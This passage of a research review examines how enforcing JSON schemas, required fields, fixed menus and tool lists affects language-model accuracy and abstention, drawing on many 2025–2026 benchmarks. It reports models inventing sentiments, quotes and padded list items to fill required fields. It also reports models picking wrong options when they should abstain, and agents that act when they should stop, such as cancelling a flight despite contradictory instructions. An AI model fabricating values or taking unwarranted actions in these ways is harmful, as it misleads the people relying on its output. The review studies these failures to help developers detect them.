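The announcement also compares the 100% score with a score below 40% for gpt-4-0613, an older model. That gap reflects the combined effect of a newer model, training on schemas and enforcement, so it does not show how much each contributed.

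### Valid JSON and correct values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested whether models that return valid JSON also fill it with the right values. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each field of the reply with a checked answer. They used 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings, all converted to text beforehand so that the models' ability to process images and audio would not affect the scores. The main test put the schema in the prompt but did not enforce it, so it measured the models' output without a mask.

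Every model returned valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right overall. The best score was 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings. GPT-5.4's output matched the schema on 99.97% of the Wikipedia records, yet only 48.6% of its replies were correct in every field. In one meeting record, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", an error that no schema check would detect.

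The scoring is strict, so these figures somewhat overstate the problem. A field scores zero if the model writes "United States" where the answer key has "American", or lists the right items in a different order. Several of the researchers work for a company whose model ranked sixth. Nearly every model has a gap of 15 to 25 percentage points between valid form and correct values, which neither the strict scoring nor the researchers' affiliation fully explains.

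Singh and colleagues then enforced the schema for three of the models on the 115 meeting records, keeping the prompt the same. The share of correct values changed by between −0.007 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark gives an invalid reply zero for all its values, so this change reflects both how many replies were valid and how accurate their values were. The last column gives a rough accuracy for the valid replies alone, calculated by dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid replies. The table's figures are percentages, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with enforcement.

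| Model | Valid JSON | Correct values | Correct values among valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0, then 95.6 | 23.7, then 27.0 | 27.6, then 28.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3, then 86.9 | 19.0, then 21.2 | 24.6, then 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9, then 80.8 | 18.0, then 17.3 | 20.7, then 21.4 |

Enforcement changed how many replies counted but had almost no effect on their accuracy, since the last column changes by less than one point for every model. With only three models and 115 records, the test could have missed a small effect, but the results show no sign of a large one in either direction.

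None of the models reached 100% valid JSON under enforcement, and GPT-5.4 became less reliable. Truncation is a likely cause, because the test capped replies at 2,048 tokens and long meetings call for long answers. A mask can keep each token legal, but the reply can still reach the cap before the JSON is complete.

### Wrong answers in valid form

Small models have more trouble following formats, so more of their output needs correcting to fit. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic, string handling, object tracking and tool calls. Ray compared replies where the prompt only asked for JSON with replies where the decoder enforced a schema, and counted valid replies with wrong answers separately. The table shows the outcome per 100 replies.

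| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Invalid | 38.5 | 0.0 |

Enforcement replaced the invalid replies with valid but wrong answers. A program that accepts only valid JSON would have received about as many right answers as before, but nearly 40 more wrong ones per 100 requests.

Accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0% under enforcement, counting correct answers even when the output was malformed. Arithmetic accuracy fell the most, from 32.2% to 5.3%. The enforced schema had a field only for the answer, so the models could not write out their working. In a smaller test on four models, adding a reasoning field raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, compared with 31.5% when the prompt asked for JSON. Letting the models reason freely and formatting the answer afterwards gave 40.7%. Much of the loss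 therefore seems to come from a schema that leaves no room for reasoning.

The effect also differed between models. The two Qwen models lost 11.9 and 20.0 points, while SmolLM2 improved because it had handled JSON so poorly without a mask. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 15.3 points, so the loss is not limited to the smallest models.

In Ray's calendar task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn 200 requests into calls to a scheduling tool. When the prompt asked for JSON, every call was valid and 91.5% were correct. When the schema was enforced, every call was still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, when asked to book 30 minutes with Leo, the model produced a valid call for 180 minutes.

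The mask alone is very unlikely to have caused this drop. All 200 replies were valid without it, so the feasible mass must have been close to 1. Something else probably changed along with enforcement. The grammar may have required a field order or spacing that the validity check ignores, or the serving software may have had a fault. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two serving programs ran it, and one needed a patch before the tests would work.

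The prompts may also have differed. The prompt Ray prints does not list the fields the schema requires, and a model could hardly have guessed them all 200 times out of 200. The calendar result is therefore weak evidence that masking harms reasoning, but better evidence that turning on enforcement in a real system can change the answers without changing the validity rate.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested enforcement on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 14 tasks such as copying details from a receipt or filling in a given schema. Enforcement raised validity to 100% for all five models. The content score of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.771 to 0.986 with one of the two enforcement tools, and that of Qwen3-0.6B rose from 0.871 to 0.943. Qwen3-4B had a perfect score with and without enforcement.

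The tasks explain most of the disagreement with Ray. Copying a price from a receipt requires no step-by-step reasoning, and the usual error was to write "4.98" in quotation marks where the schema required a number. A mask corrects that error completely because the value was already right. Each task counts for about 7 percentage points of a model's average, so a few such corrections produce a large gain.

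Enforcement did not help when a model had misunderstood the task. One request required both a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B called only the search tool, with or without a mask, which the schema allowed. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under enforcement, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the scoring checked only that each parameter was present.

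### Self-critique inside a schema

An enforced schema can also affect how a model describes its own mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested Qwen3-8B on questions that required combining facts from several passages. When its answer was wrong, the model was told so, wrote a critique and tried again. It wrote the critique either in free text or under a grammar that made it choose one of five error types and then state a rule for the next attempt. The error types included retrieving the wrong passage, inventing facts, faulty inference and bad formatting.

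Every enforced critique had the required form, but 96 of the 100 first critiques blamed formatting. In 58 cases the model repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Final accuracy was 38% with enforced critiques and 50% with free-text critiques. A developer who read the logs might start by rewriting the output instructions, even where the model had used the wrong passage.

However, some of those diagnoses were correct. In one case, "Three" counted as wrong because the expected answer was "three centuries". The free-text critique correctly described the reply as essentially right, but the model then repeated it. The enforced critique included an instruction to write "Three centuries", which was scored as correct.

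The drop in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. The 12-point difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.059), and Zhou had selected 55 of the 100 questions because the free-text version had eventually solved them, which favours that version. The mask was also not the only difference, since only the masked version had a list of error types and required the model to pick one before explaining the error. A fairer test of enforcement would compare it with a version that asks for the same types in the prompt, without a grammar. The result shows that a valid critique can fail to identify the error, but doesn't establish that the mask caused the failure.

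### Training models to follow schemas

Developers can train a model to follow a format in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of correct output. In reinforcement learning, it writes several replies, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to the same Llama models in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. Their software scored each reply by how much of it was valid, because pass-or-fail scores would have given the model little to learn from when most replies failed.

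The tests used difficult schemas from real software, some with extra instructions about passwords, file paths or special characters. The models also answered standard test questions in JSON, including general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, with no mask in any condition.

| Training | Schema followed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
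| None beyond the original model | 36.5 | 95.9 | 85.6 | 71.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.6 | 89.5 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 70.7 |

Training a model to follow a format can also lower its task accuracy. Reinforcement learning more than doubled compliance and reduced accuracy less than fine-tuning did, but both methods lowered the GSM8K score by at least five points. Fine-tuning on schemas without added examples of conversation and tool use lowered it to 78.4%. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B improved on both mathematics tests after reinforcement learning but lost 4.4 points on MMLU.

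The MATH-500 column probably measures JSON formatting as well as mathematical ability. GPT-4o scored only 41.4% on the same test, less than half the score of the untrained 8B model, which is hard to believe as a measure of mathematical ability. Formulas contain backslashes, which a model must escape in JSON, and Lu and colleagues attribute some gains in accuracy to fewer parsing errors.

Fine-tuning also made the 8B model worse at abstaining. When no available tool suited a request, the fine-tuned model correctly called none 25.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the original model using its standard tool format. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 65.7%. A model that has learned to fill in schemas may therefore fill one in when it should not, even without a mask forcing it to.

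Reinforcement learning has also raised compliance in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) reports that the share of the model's outputs matching moderately complex schemas rose from 60.55% to 81.10%. These figures don't measure whether the values in the outputs were correct.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, measured both on a harder task. Their models read a description of a business process and produced a flowchart in a standard notation, written as JSON. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B produced 36 valid charts out of 105 and Qwen 2.5 14B produced 78. Reinforcement learning raised these counts to 102 and 101. The valid charts' faithfulness to the descriptions hardly changed. Llama's score rose from 0.561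 to 0.594, and Qwen's fell from 0.595 to 0.567, a difference that was not statistically significant.

When the researchers removed the penalty for invalid output from the reward, Qwen produced 104 valid charts, but it used one simple template for almost every description. These charts would mislead a reader much as a forced label would, because the reader can't tell from their form whether the model took the description into account. Training can therefore produce valid but uninformative output without any decoding-time control.

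### Separating training, scale and enforcement

Studies that compare trained and enforced compliance often change several things at once. The table lists what each study kept the same. For the training studies, "same model" means the same starting model.

| Comparison | Same model | Same prompt | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 93% and 100% | Yes | Not stated | Enforcement |
| OpenAI, under 40% and 100% | No | Not stated | Model generation, training and enforcement |
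| Singh and colleagues, three-model test | Yes | Yes | Enforcement |
| Singh and colleagues, ranking of 21 models | No | Yes | Size, training and vendor |
| Ray | Yes | Unclear | Enforcement, perhaps also the prompt |
| Chavan | Yes | Yes | Enforcement |
| Zhou | Yes | No | Enforcement, schema and list of error types |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Training |
| Rombach and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Training and enforcement, varied separately |

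The ranking of 21 models cannshow whether a high score comes from training on schemas or from scale. Size alone predicts little, since Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, got 79.8% of the values right on the Wikipedia passages and GPT-5 got 79.5%. It is also unclear whether schema training or scale explains why some commercial models lost no accuracy when they answered in JSON.

Rombach and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of training and enforcement, because they ran their trained models with and without a grammar. They summarise the results without giving numbers. The grammar had no clear effect on the best-trained models. It made the weaker ones somewhat more likely to produce valid charts, but did not improve the charts' quality. It could not guarantee a valid chart because it enforced only well-formed JSON with the expected top-level fields. The models had to learn the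 rules of the notation in training, such as the ban on ordinary arrows between areas that represent different organisations.

*GrammarRL* tests the reverse case, in which the mask is always on and only the training varies. The model generates several outputs under the grammar, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the grammar constraint or an answer key. An output scores well if the frozen copy assigns it a high probability given the input, and if the input is easy to reconstruct from the output. The second criterion guards against generic answers that would suit almost any input.

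Across three Llama models and three tasks, this training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained model under the same grammar. On translation from English into a written form of sign language, the 8B model's score rose from 0.611 to 0.754. The mask guaranteed valid output before and after training, so the gain came entirely from better content. This result supports the idea that a mask does less damage when the model has learned to give permitted outputs a high probability.

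Training did not always give better results. On a task of finding names in text, the trained 8B model scored 0.787, while the untrained one scored 0.857 when the decoder kept three candidate outputs at each step instead of one. A developer who changes the grammar also has to train the model again, whereas a mask can enforce the new grammar immediately.

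## Required fields and invented answers

Most of the tests described so far used questions that had an answer. But a developer usually writes a schema before any document arrives, and some documents will not contain the information a field requires. A model can point out the gap when writing prose, but in a required field it can do so only if the schema allows it. Otherwise it has to break the format or invent a value.

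### Inputs with nothing to report

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how thirteen models handle this situation, using two sets of inputs. The first was forty social-media posts on subjects such as health, finance and parenting. Each post came with engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting, so anything they wrote about the replies was invented. The second set was twenty customer-support tickets. These gave details such as call length, priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had only a note that no transcript existed in place of the conversation.

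Each model answered the same question about the same input in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON schema with an escape value in every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or null (JSON's empty value). The third was a JSON schema with required fields and no escape value. For the posts, the model had to fill this third schema by picking a sentiment from a fixed list, naming a minimum number of themes and supplying a representative reaction. Code counted a JSON reply as fabricated if it gave a concrete value where the input had no evidence for one, and another language model judged the prose. The table shows the percentage of fabricated replies for the posts.

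| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Eight smaller open-weight models | 65 to 100 | 92 to 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers and in all 40 answers with required fields. In the required fields it reported, for instance, that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes. With so few trials, its true rate in prose could be as high as 13%, but chance cannot explain a gap this large.

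Ten of the thirteen models fabricated answers 100% of the time when fields were required. The format made little difference for nine of them, because these open-weight models already fabricated in 91% of prose answers on average. GPT-5.5 is the only model that almost never fabricated in prose but always did in the required fields.

Claude Haiku broke the schema in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus broke it in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in 13%. Sonnet filled in the form and fabricated in 90%, slightly less often than when it answered in prose. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training and not from size, since the smallest and largest of the three models resisted while the middle one did not. The results count against a simple rule that larger models resist more, but three models are too few to establish the cause.

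A refusal that breaks the schema is honest, but a program expecting JSON will treat it as an error. Adding an escape value, which lets the model decline to answer within the schema, worked perfectly for GPT-5.5. Haiku, however, invented data in 58% of trials when every field had an escape value, and never did when the schema had none. A developer who added escape values to stop Haiku's parse errors would often have received invented data instead.

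On the tickets, GPT-5.5's fabrication rate again rose from 0% in prose to 100% with required fields, but none of the Claude models fabricated anything in any format. When the fields were required, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose in all 20 trials, and Opus returned JSON of its own design with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. All four closed models filled in every field correctly when the ticket included a transcript, so general caution does not explain the refusals. Usman suggests that safety training may penalise attributing invented words to a customer more than characterising a crowd. The ticket schema also included a verbatim quote, which makes the invention harder to overlook. Whatever the reason, Sonnet's behaviour on one kind of form did not predict its behaviour on the other.

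### Requesting a schema and enforcing it

Usman reached the four closed models through their vendors' command-line tools and only asked for JSON, without applying a mask. GPT-5.5 could have answered in prose, as Haiku did, but it filled in the fields. The jump from 2% to 100% therefore shows the effect of requesting a schema, but not what masking would add. A mask might have changed little for GPT-5.5, since the model was already writing permitted values. It would have blocked all of Haiku's prose refusals, but the study doesn't show what Haiku would have written instead.

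*ExtractBench* (2026) ran closed models under their vendors' own schema enforcement. It notes that a model only asked for JSON can skip a difficult field or return null. It measured validity and accuracy, but not whether the models invented answers.

Usman enforced a grammar on five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Without an escape value, they fabricated in 98 to 100% of trials. This figure follows almost automatically from the set-up, because the sentiment field permits only concrete values and the scoring counts every concrete value as a fabrication. (The proof that masking cannot lower accuracy does not apply, since the grammar forbids the right answer.)

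A second enforced test is more informative because its grammar let models decline to answer. They could give "insufficient_evidence" for the sentiment and the level of controversy, and null for the other fields. All five models still fabricated answers in every trial. Usman counts 203 trials, although the published table accounts for only 200. A reply was judged fabricated or not by its sentiment, themes and representative reaction, and no model declined to fill in any of these three fields. Models declined twelve times, always for the level of controversy.

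Measuring directly what enforcement adds requires keeping the prompt the same. Barali and Paudel (2026) did this in *Padding to k* with eight newer open-weight models and 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements, each with a checked list of the true items. They asked the models to list those items under a schema that set a minimum list length. The middle column of the table gives the percentage of lists with too many entries when the document had fewer items than the minimum of three or five. The last column gives the percentage of replies that listed something when the document had no true items and the minimum was one.

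| Schema | Too few items in the document | No items in the document |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4 | 42.3 |
| Same prompt, minimum enforced | 90.1 | 82.4 |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0 | 30.0 |

Showing the models the minimum raised the share of padded lists by 21 percentage points, and enforcing it added another 35. Part of the second increase is again automatic, because a grammar that requires three entries prevents a model from listing only one. The models could have filled the extra entries with a phrase such as "none found", but they seldom did. Showing a minimum did not lengthen the lists when a document already contained enough items, so the padding came from documents with too few.

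Some software checks a finished reply against the schema and, if the reply fails, sends the error message back to the model. This has a similar effect without a mask. Barali and Paudel tried it on lists shorter than the minimum, many of which had been correct. After one retry, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's lists with too many entries rose from 10% to 69%.

### Fixed lists and free text

The ticket results show which fields GPT-5.5 filled with inventions. It made up a sentiment in 20 of 20 tickets, for example inferring that a customer was "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It made up complaints in 3 tickets and a quote in none. The quote field accepted any text, so the model wrote "no quote available". (The paper's abstract states that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard, but these counts do not support that.)

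A model can write "no quote available" in a text field, and a reader will see that the ticket had no quote. A field with a fixed list of values accepts only what the developer thought to include. If the list has no option for missing information, the model may enter "frustrated" for a ticket that has no transcript, and schema enforcement cannot catch the error because "frustrated" is a permitted value. The separate field for refusals does not help either, since OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes it as covering safety refusals, not missing data. A dashboard that counts frustrated customers would therefore include the invented ones along with the real ones.

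Lists of text can also mislead when a model pads them with text from the source. One receipt in Barali and Paudel's collection recorded a single purchase, "ALMOND CHOCO CREAM CHEESE". When asked for at least three items, Qwen3.5-9B added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". Both appear on the receipt, so a program that checks whether each entry occurs in the source would accept them. This check would have accepted about 47% of the surplus entries that models wrote when the prompt included a minimum.

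Usman recommends that developers add an escape value to every required field whose fixed list lacks one. This takes almost no effort, and it would have prevented every fabrication in the GPT-5.5 tests. How well it works for other models depends on whether they use the escape value.

### Why models leave the escape value unused

The open-weight models used the escape value for controversy, where they lost nothing by using it, but never for the fields that mattered. Usman argues that they had noticed the option and avoided it where using it meant giving up an answer.

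The evidence for this pattern is limited, because only two of the five models used the escape value in any field. Qwen2.5 7B accounted for nine of the twelve uses and Llama 3.1 8B for three. All five models had also fabricated in 82 to 100% of their prose answers, where they were free to abstain. A model that treats thousands of likes as a sign of approval might report insufficient evidence about controversy, where the number of likes is less relevant, but not about sentiment. That would produce the same pattern without any avoidance.

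A grammar can also permit a value that the model rarely or never chooses. Suppose that at the sentiment field a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30, "negative" and "mixed" 0.15 each, and the escape value 0.25. These allowed values sum to 0.85, so after rescaling "positive" has 0.35 and the escape value 0.29. Greedy decoding then picks "positive" every time, and a count of outputs shows zero uses of the escape value even though it was a close second. Usman reports counts, not probabilities, so we can't tell from the results whether the escape value was a close second or had almost no weight.

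Instructions can also affect whether a model invents answers. Phi-4, one of the three models that never used the escape value under enforcement, fabricated answers in every required-field reply. When Usman told it not to infer sentiment, it returned null in every field instead. Those nulls broke the requested schema, and an enforced grammar without an escape value would have forbidden them. The same instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or two Gemma models, though Usman tested each only ten times.

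Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *PEN-STACK*, found that instructions had a much larger effect in a different setting. They asked three models for 240 technical quantities about genome editing that none could determine without specialised software. With a plain prompt, the models invented 97 to 100% of them. With a warning against fabrication, two models invented none and a model with 1.5 billion parameters invented five. The test shows that even a small model can withhold an answer when instructed to, although it did not involve a fixed menu of answers.

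Barali and Paudel combined the two by allowing "N/A" in an enforced schema and adding a line to the prompt that said when to use it. For documents with no items, this cut the share of replies that listed something from 82% to 30%, which was lower than with no minimum. On documents with fewer items than the minimum, Ministral 3 14B padded 24% of its lists, down from 97%. The two smallest models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, still padded 90% and 83%, and both had fabricated in every trial when Usman offered them an escape value. Very small models therefore seem to ignore the option, but open-weight models in general do not. In Usman's own results, Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in 40% of trials with the escape schema, although the paper states that all nine open-weight models ignore it.

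A model can also overuse an escape value. With "N/A" available, Ministral left out 29% of the items that were in the documents, compared with 10% when the minimum was enforced without "N/A".

One result supports part of Usman's view. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its reasoning mentioned the shortage of items in nearly nine out of ten padded replies, based on a search for key phrases. Reasoning also raised the rate of padding from about 45% to 82%. The schema in this test was only a request, so the model could have returned a short list. Noticing the shortage is evidently not enough to make a model report it, but this does not show that the model was protecting its answer.

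*PhantomFill* has a single author, covers two subject areas and bases each figure on 10 to 53 trials. The command-line tools may also have added their own instructions. Usman argues that these could only have weakened the effect, but a tool built for programmers might equally have strengthened it by encouraging the models to follow formats. The contrast between GPT-5.5's prose and its required fields is large enough to be credible despite these doubts, but the evidence for the claims about what the models notice and decline is too weak.

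### Multiple-choice questions with no valid option

The same behaviour appears when a question has a definite answer that is missing from the options. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. The models could pick one of the remaining options or answer "ABSTAIN", and nothing was enforced during decoding. The prompt told them to abstain if no option was correct, and gave four points for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining.

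All nine models sometimes chose a wrong option, from 9.9% of the time for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52.2% for GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5 did so 11.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7%. Lack of knowledge explains little of this, because models still chose a wrong option 8.6% to 45.5% of the time on questions they had answered correctly all three times with the full menu.

GPT-5 mini's written reasoning suggests why. It correctly calculated one sum as about 1.582, identified 1.618 as the "closest choice", and selected it. On another question it found the right answer, 3, which was not on the list, and concluded that the question must have meant a related problem whose answer was 6. Models seem to apply the exam convention that one of the options is always right. This is a simpler explanation than a reluctance to abstain, and it could also apply to forms with required fields. A reader who saw only the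 selected option could not tell that the model had calculated a different answer.

Telling the model explicitly that every option might be wrong helped more than changing the penalty for a wrong answer. When the prompt gave the scoring rule without that instruction, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it could reliably solve. With the instruction, the figure was 9%. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the results by no more than about 1.5 points for any model. The scoring rule did give models some reason to guess. With four points at stake and a penalty of one, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 20%. But a model guessing for that reason should have guessed less as the penalty rose.

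These models had permission to abstain and a way to do it. A grammar that listed only the other options would have turned every abstention into a wrong answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about menus of software tools, where a model cannot abstain if the grammar has no option for it.

### Forced-choice surveys

Researchers ran into this problem earlier, when they gave language models opinion surveys. Many used the Political Compass Test, which presents 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed twelve studies that had applied the test to language models and found that ten used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers.

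Ten models then received the propositions and the four answers without being required to choose one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not hold opinions and 63 set out arguments on both sides. Prompts that demanded an answer, some adding that the user would otherwise lose their job, raised GPT-3.5's rate of valid answers to at least 81% but had little effect on GPT-4. Studies that placed GPT-3.5 on a political map were therefore often mapping answers that it gave only when pressed.

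Röttger and colleagues also compared the forced choices with longer pieces of writing, such as blog posts, on the same propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in open text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23, and neither model shifted in the opposite direction on any proposition. The comparison shows that restricting a model to fixed options can reverse its answer as well as replace an abstention. It does not show what a model would write without pressure to take a side, because the open-text prompts also asked for a clear stance. Answers were unstable in both formats. In multiple choice, small changes to the wording of the question, such as asking for a "view" instead of "thoughts", led GPT-3.5 to give contradictory answers on 23 propositions.

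These models are long out of date, and the pressure to choose came from prompts rather than masks, but the method is still in use. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same test across millions of replies. It acknowledged that fixed choices miss much of what a model would write in open text, but considered open questions too expensive at that scale. A cheaper safeguard would be to ask a sample of the questions without forcing a choice and publish the share of replies that pick no side.

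## Tool menus and the option to call nothing

Many language models use tools, such as a web search, a calculator or a program that sends email. The model receives the user's request along with a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it takes. It then replies in text or writes a tool call, which other software runs. A tool-calling router only names the tool that should handle the request, or answers "None" if no tool fits.

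Calling no tool is a form of abstention, and it matters for safety because a call has effects outside the conversation. Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *T-Lens* that an inappropriate call can leak a user's data or trigger an unwanted action. In one of their examples, a user asked a model for the area of a triangle, and the only tool available was a body-mass-index calculator. The model still made a well-formed call to the calculator, entering the triangle's height as a person's height.

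Large models also act when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, in which one task was feasible and the other contained a reason not to act. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A model that completed the feasible task was no more likely to stop on the other task in the pair.

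### One prompt under three conditions

A developer can stop a router from inventing tool names by masking every token that does not continue a name on a menu. *The Format Tax* found that enforcing a format lowers the accuracy of open-weight models by only 1.6 points on average, but it cautions against extending its results to function calling. A menu controls content, because it restricts which answers the model can give.

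*Repair, Not Improvement* measured how a menu affects abstention when "None" is one of the options. It tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 200 pairs of questions from the MetaTool benchmark. The two questions in a pair contain the same user request and each list ten tools, but only one list includes a tool that fits. The models received each request in English and in Korean, with the tool names and instructions always in English.

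Every prompt told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied. The study ran each prompt in three ways:

- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **One line:** generation stopped at the first line break.
- **Menu:** the model had one line, and a mask allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

A menu limits the tokens the model can write and ends the reply as soon as the model has written an option. The one-line condition is necessary because comparing only free generation with the menu would combine these two effects. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models correctly answered "None" when no tool fitted.

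| Model and language | Free | One line | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 |

For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at one line lowered abstention accuracy by 20.0 points, and adding the menu then raised it by 19.5. A test without the one-line condition would have shown only the net loss of 0.5 points, which looks like almost no effect.

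The prompts with no suitable tool also contained two worked examples answered "None", which the other prompts lacked. These examples probably raised the abstention scores, but they applied equally in all three conditions, so they do not explain the differences between conditions.

### Fewer abstentions and better tool choice

The menu significantly lowered abstention accuracy compared with free generation in four of the six rows, by up to 29.5 points, and significantly raised it in none. The models still chose "None" in 35% to 64% of the cases where it was correct, whereas some models had ignored the escape values in enforced schemas. But when no tool fitted, the 0.6B and 1.7B models named one 17 to 24 points more often with the menu than without it.

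When a tool did fit, every model chose the right one more often with the menu than in free generation, in both languages. The next table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model and language | Free | One line | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
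| 4B, Korean | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

The 4B model's very large gains have a different explanation from the others. In free generation, the model often named several tools, which the scoring counted as wrong. Stopping it after one line removed most of those errors, even without the menu.

Whether a menu helps overall depends on how often users ask for something that no tool can do. For the 1.7B model in English, the menu lowered accuracy by 26.5 points on requests without a suitable tool and raised it by 11.2 points on the rest. If all errors count equally, the menu lowers total accuracy once more than about 30% of requests have no suitable tool. That threshold is lower if a wrong call does more harm than a missed one.

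### Repaired replies

In the study, adding the menu when replies had already been cut to one line turned 698 wrong replies into correct abstentions over five runs of every question. In 545 of these, the one-line reply had contained no readable answer. None of the 698 had been a correct "None" that the scoring rejected for coming after a tool name, so the menu did not recover decisions that the models had already written in the wrong format.

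The remaining 153 replies had been readable but wrong, and in those the menu improved the model's choice. But the accuracy figures imply that adding the menu to the one-line limit also turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into tool calls.

Software that receives a repaired "None" cannot tell it from one that the model would have written unaided.

Evidence is mixed on whether unreadable replies explain the menu's benefit. In a wider comparison of sixteen models, the benefit depended on how many abstention questions a model got wrong without the menu. It made no detectable difference whether those errors were unreadable replies or clear wrong answers.

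### The threshold near 0.48

The study also recorded the masked probability, which is the share of the first token's probability that the menu would remove (one minus the feasible mass). An analysis added after the main results found that the relation between masked probability and the menu's effect on individual questions bends at 0.48 (with an interval from 0.32 to 0.52). Masked probability strongly predicted the size of the penalty above that point but did not predict it below.

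A bend near one half is plausible. The study used greedy decoding, so the mask changed the first token only if it forbade the most probable one. A forbidden token with more than half the probability is always the most probable, so masking it always changed the first token.

But 0.48 is not a safe limit. Among the abstentions that the 1.7B model had got right in both languages with the one-line limit, the menu made 14% wrong in English where it removed less than 3% of the probability, and 62% where it removed between 20% and 33%. Both ranges are below 0.48, though each percentage comes from a couple of dozen questions or fewer. The recorded values for removed probability are also lower bounds and cover only the first token, so they miss any effect of the mask later in a tool's name.

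A high value doesn't show whether the menu will help or hurt, either. Among abstentions that had been correct, a high value predicted more losses for the 1.7B and 4B models. Across all questions with no suitable tool, high values were associated with better results from the menu, probably because many of them came from unreadable replies.

The prompt format also affects the results. The main tests gave the models plain text to continue, although their developers document only a chat format. With the chat format, the 4B model's median masked probability in English rose from 0.27 to 0.99, while unreadable replies fell from 9.2% to 0.5%. The models tended to begin by repeating the cue "tool:", which begins no menu entry, so the mask mostly blocked this habit of phrasing. In an ordinary chat product, a menu would have fewer unreadable replies to prevent, and the threshold would be of little use.

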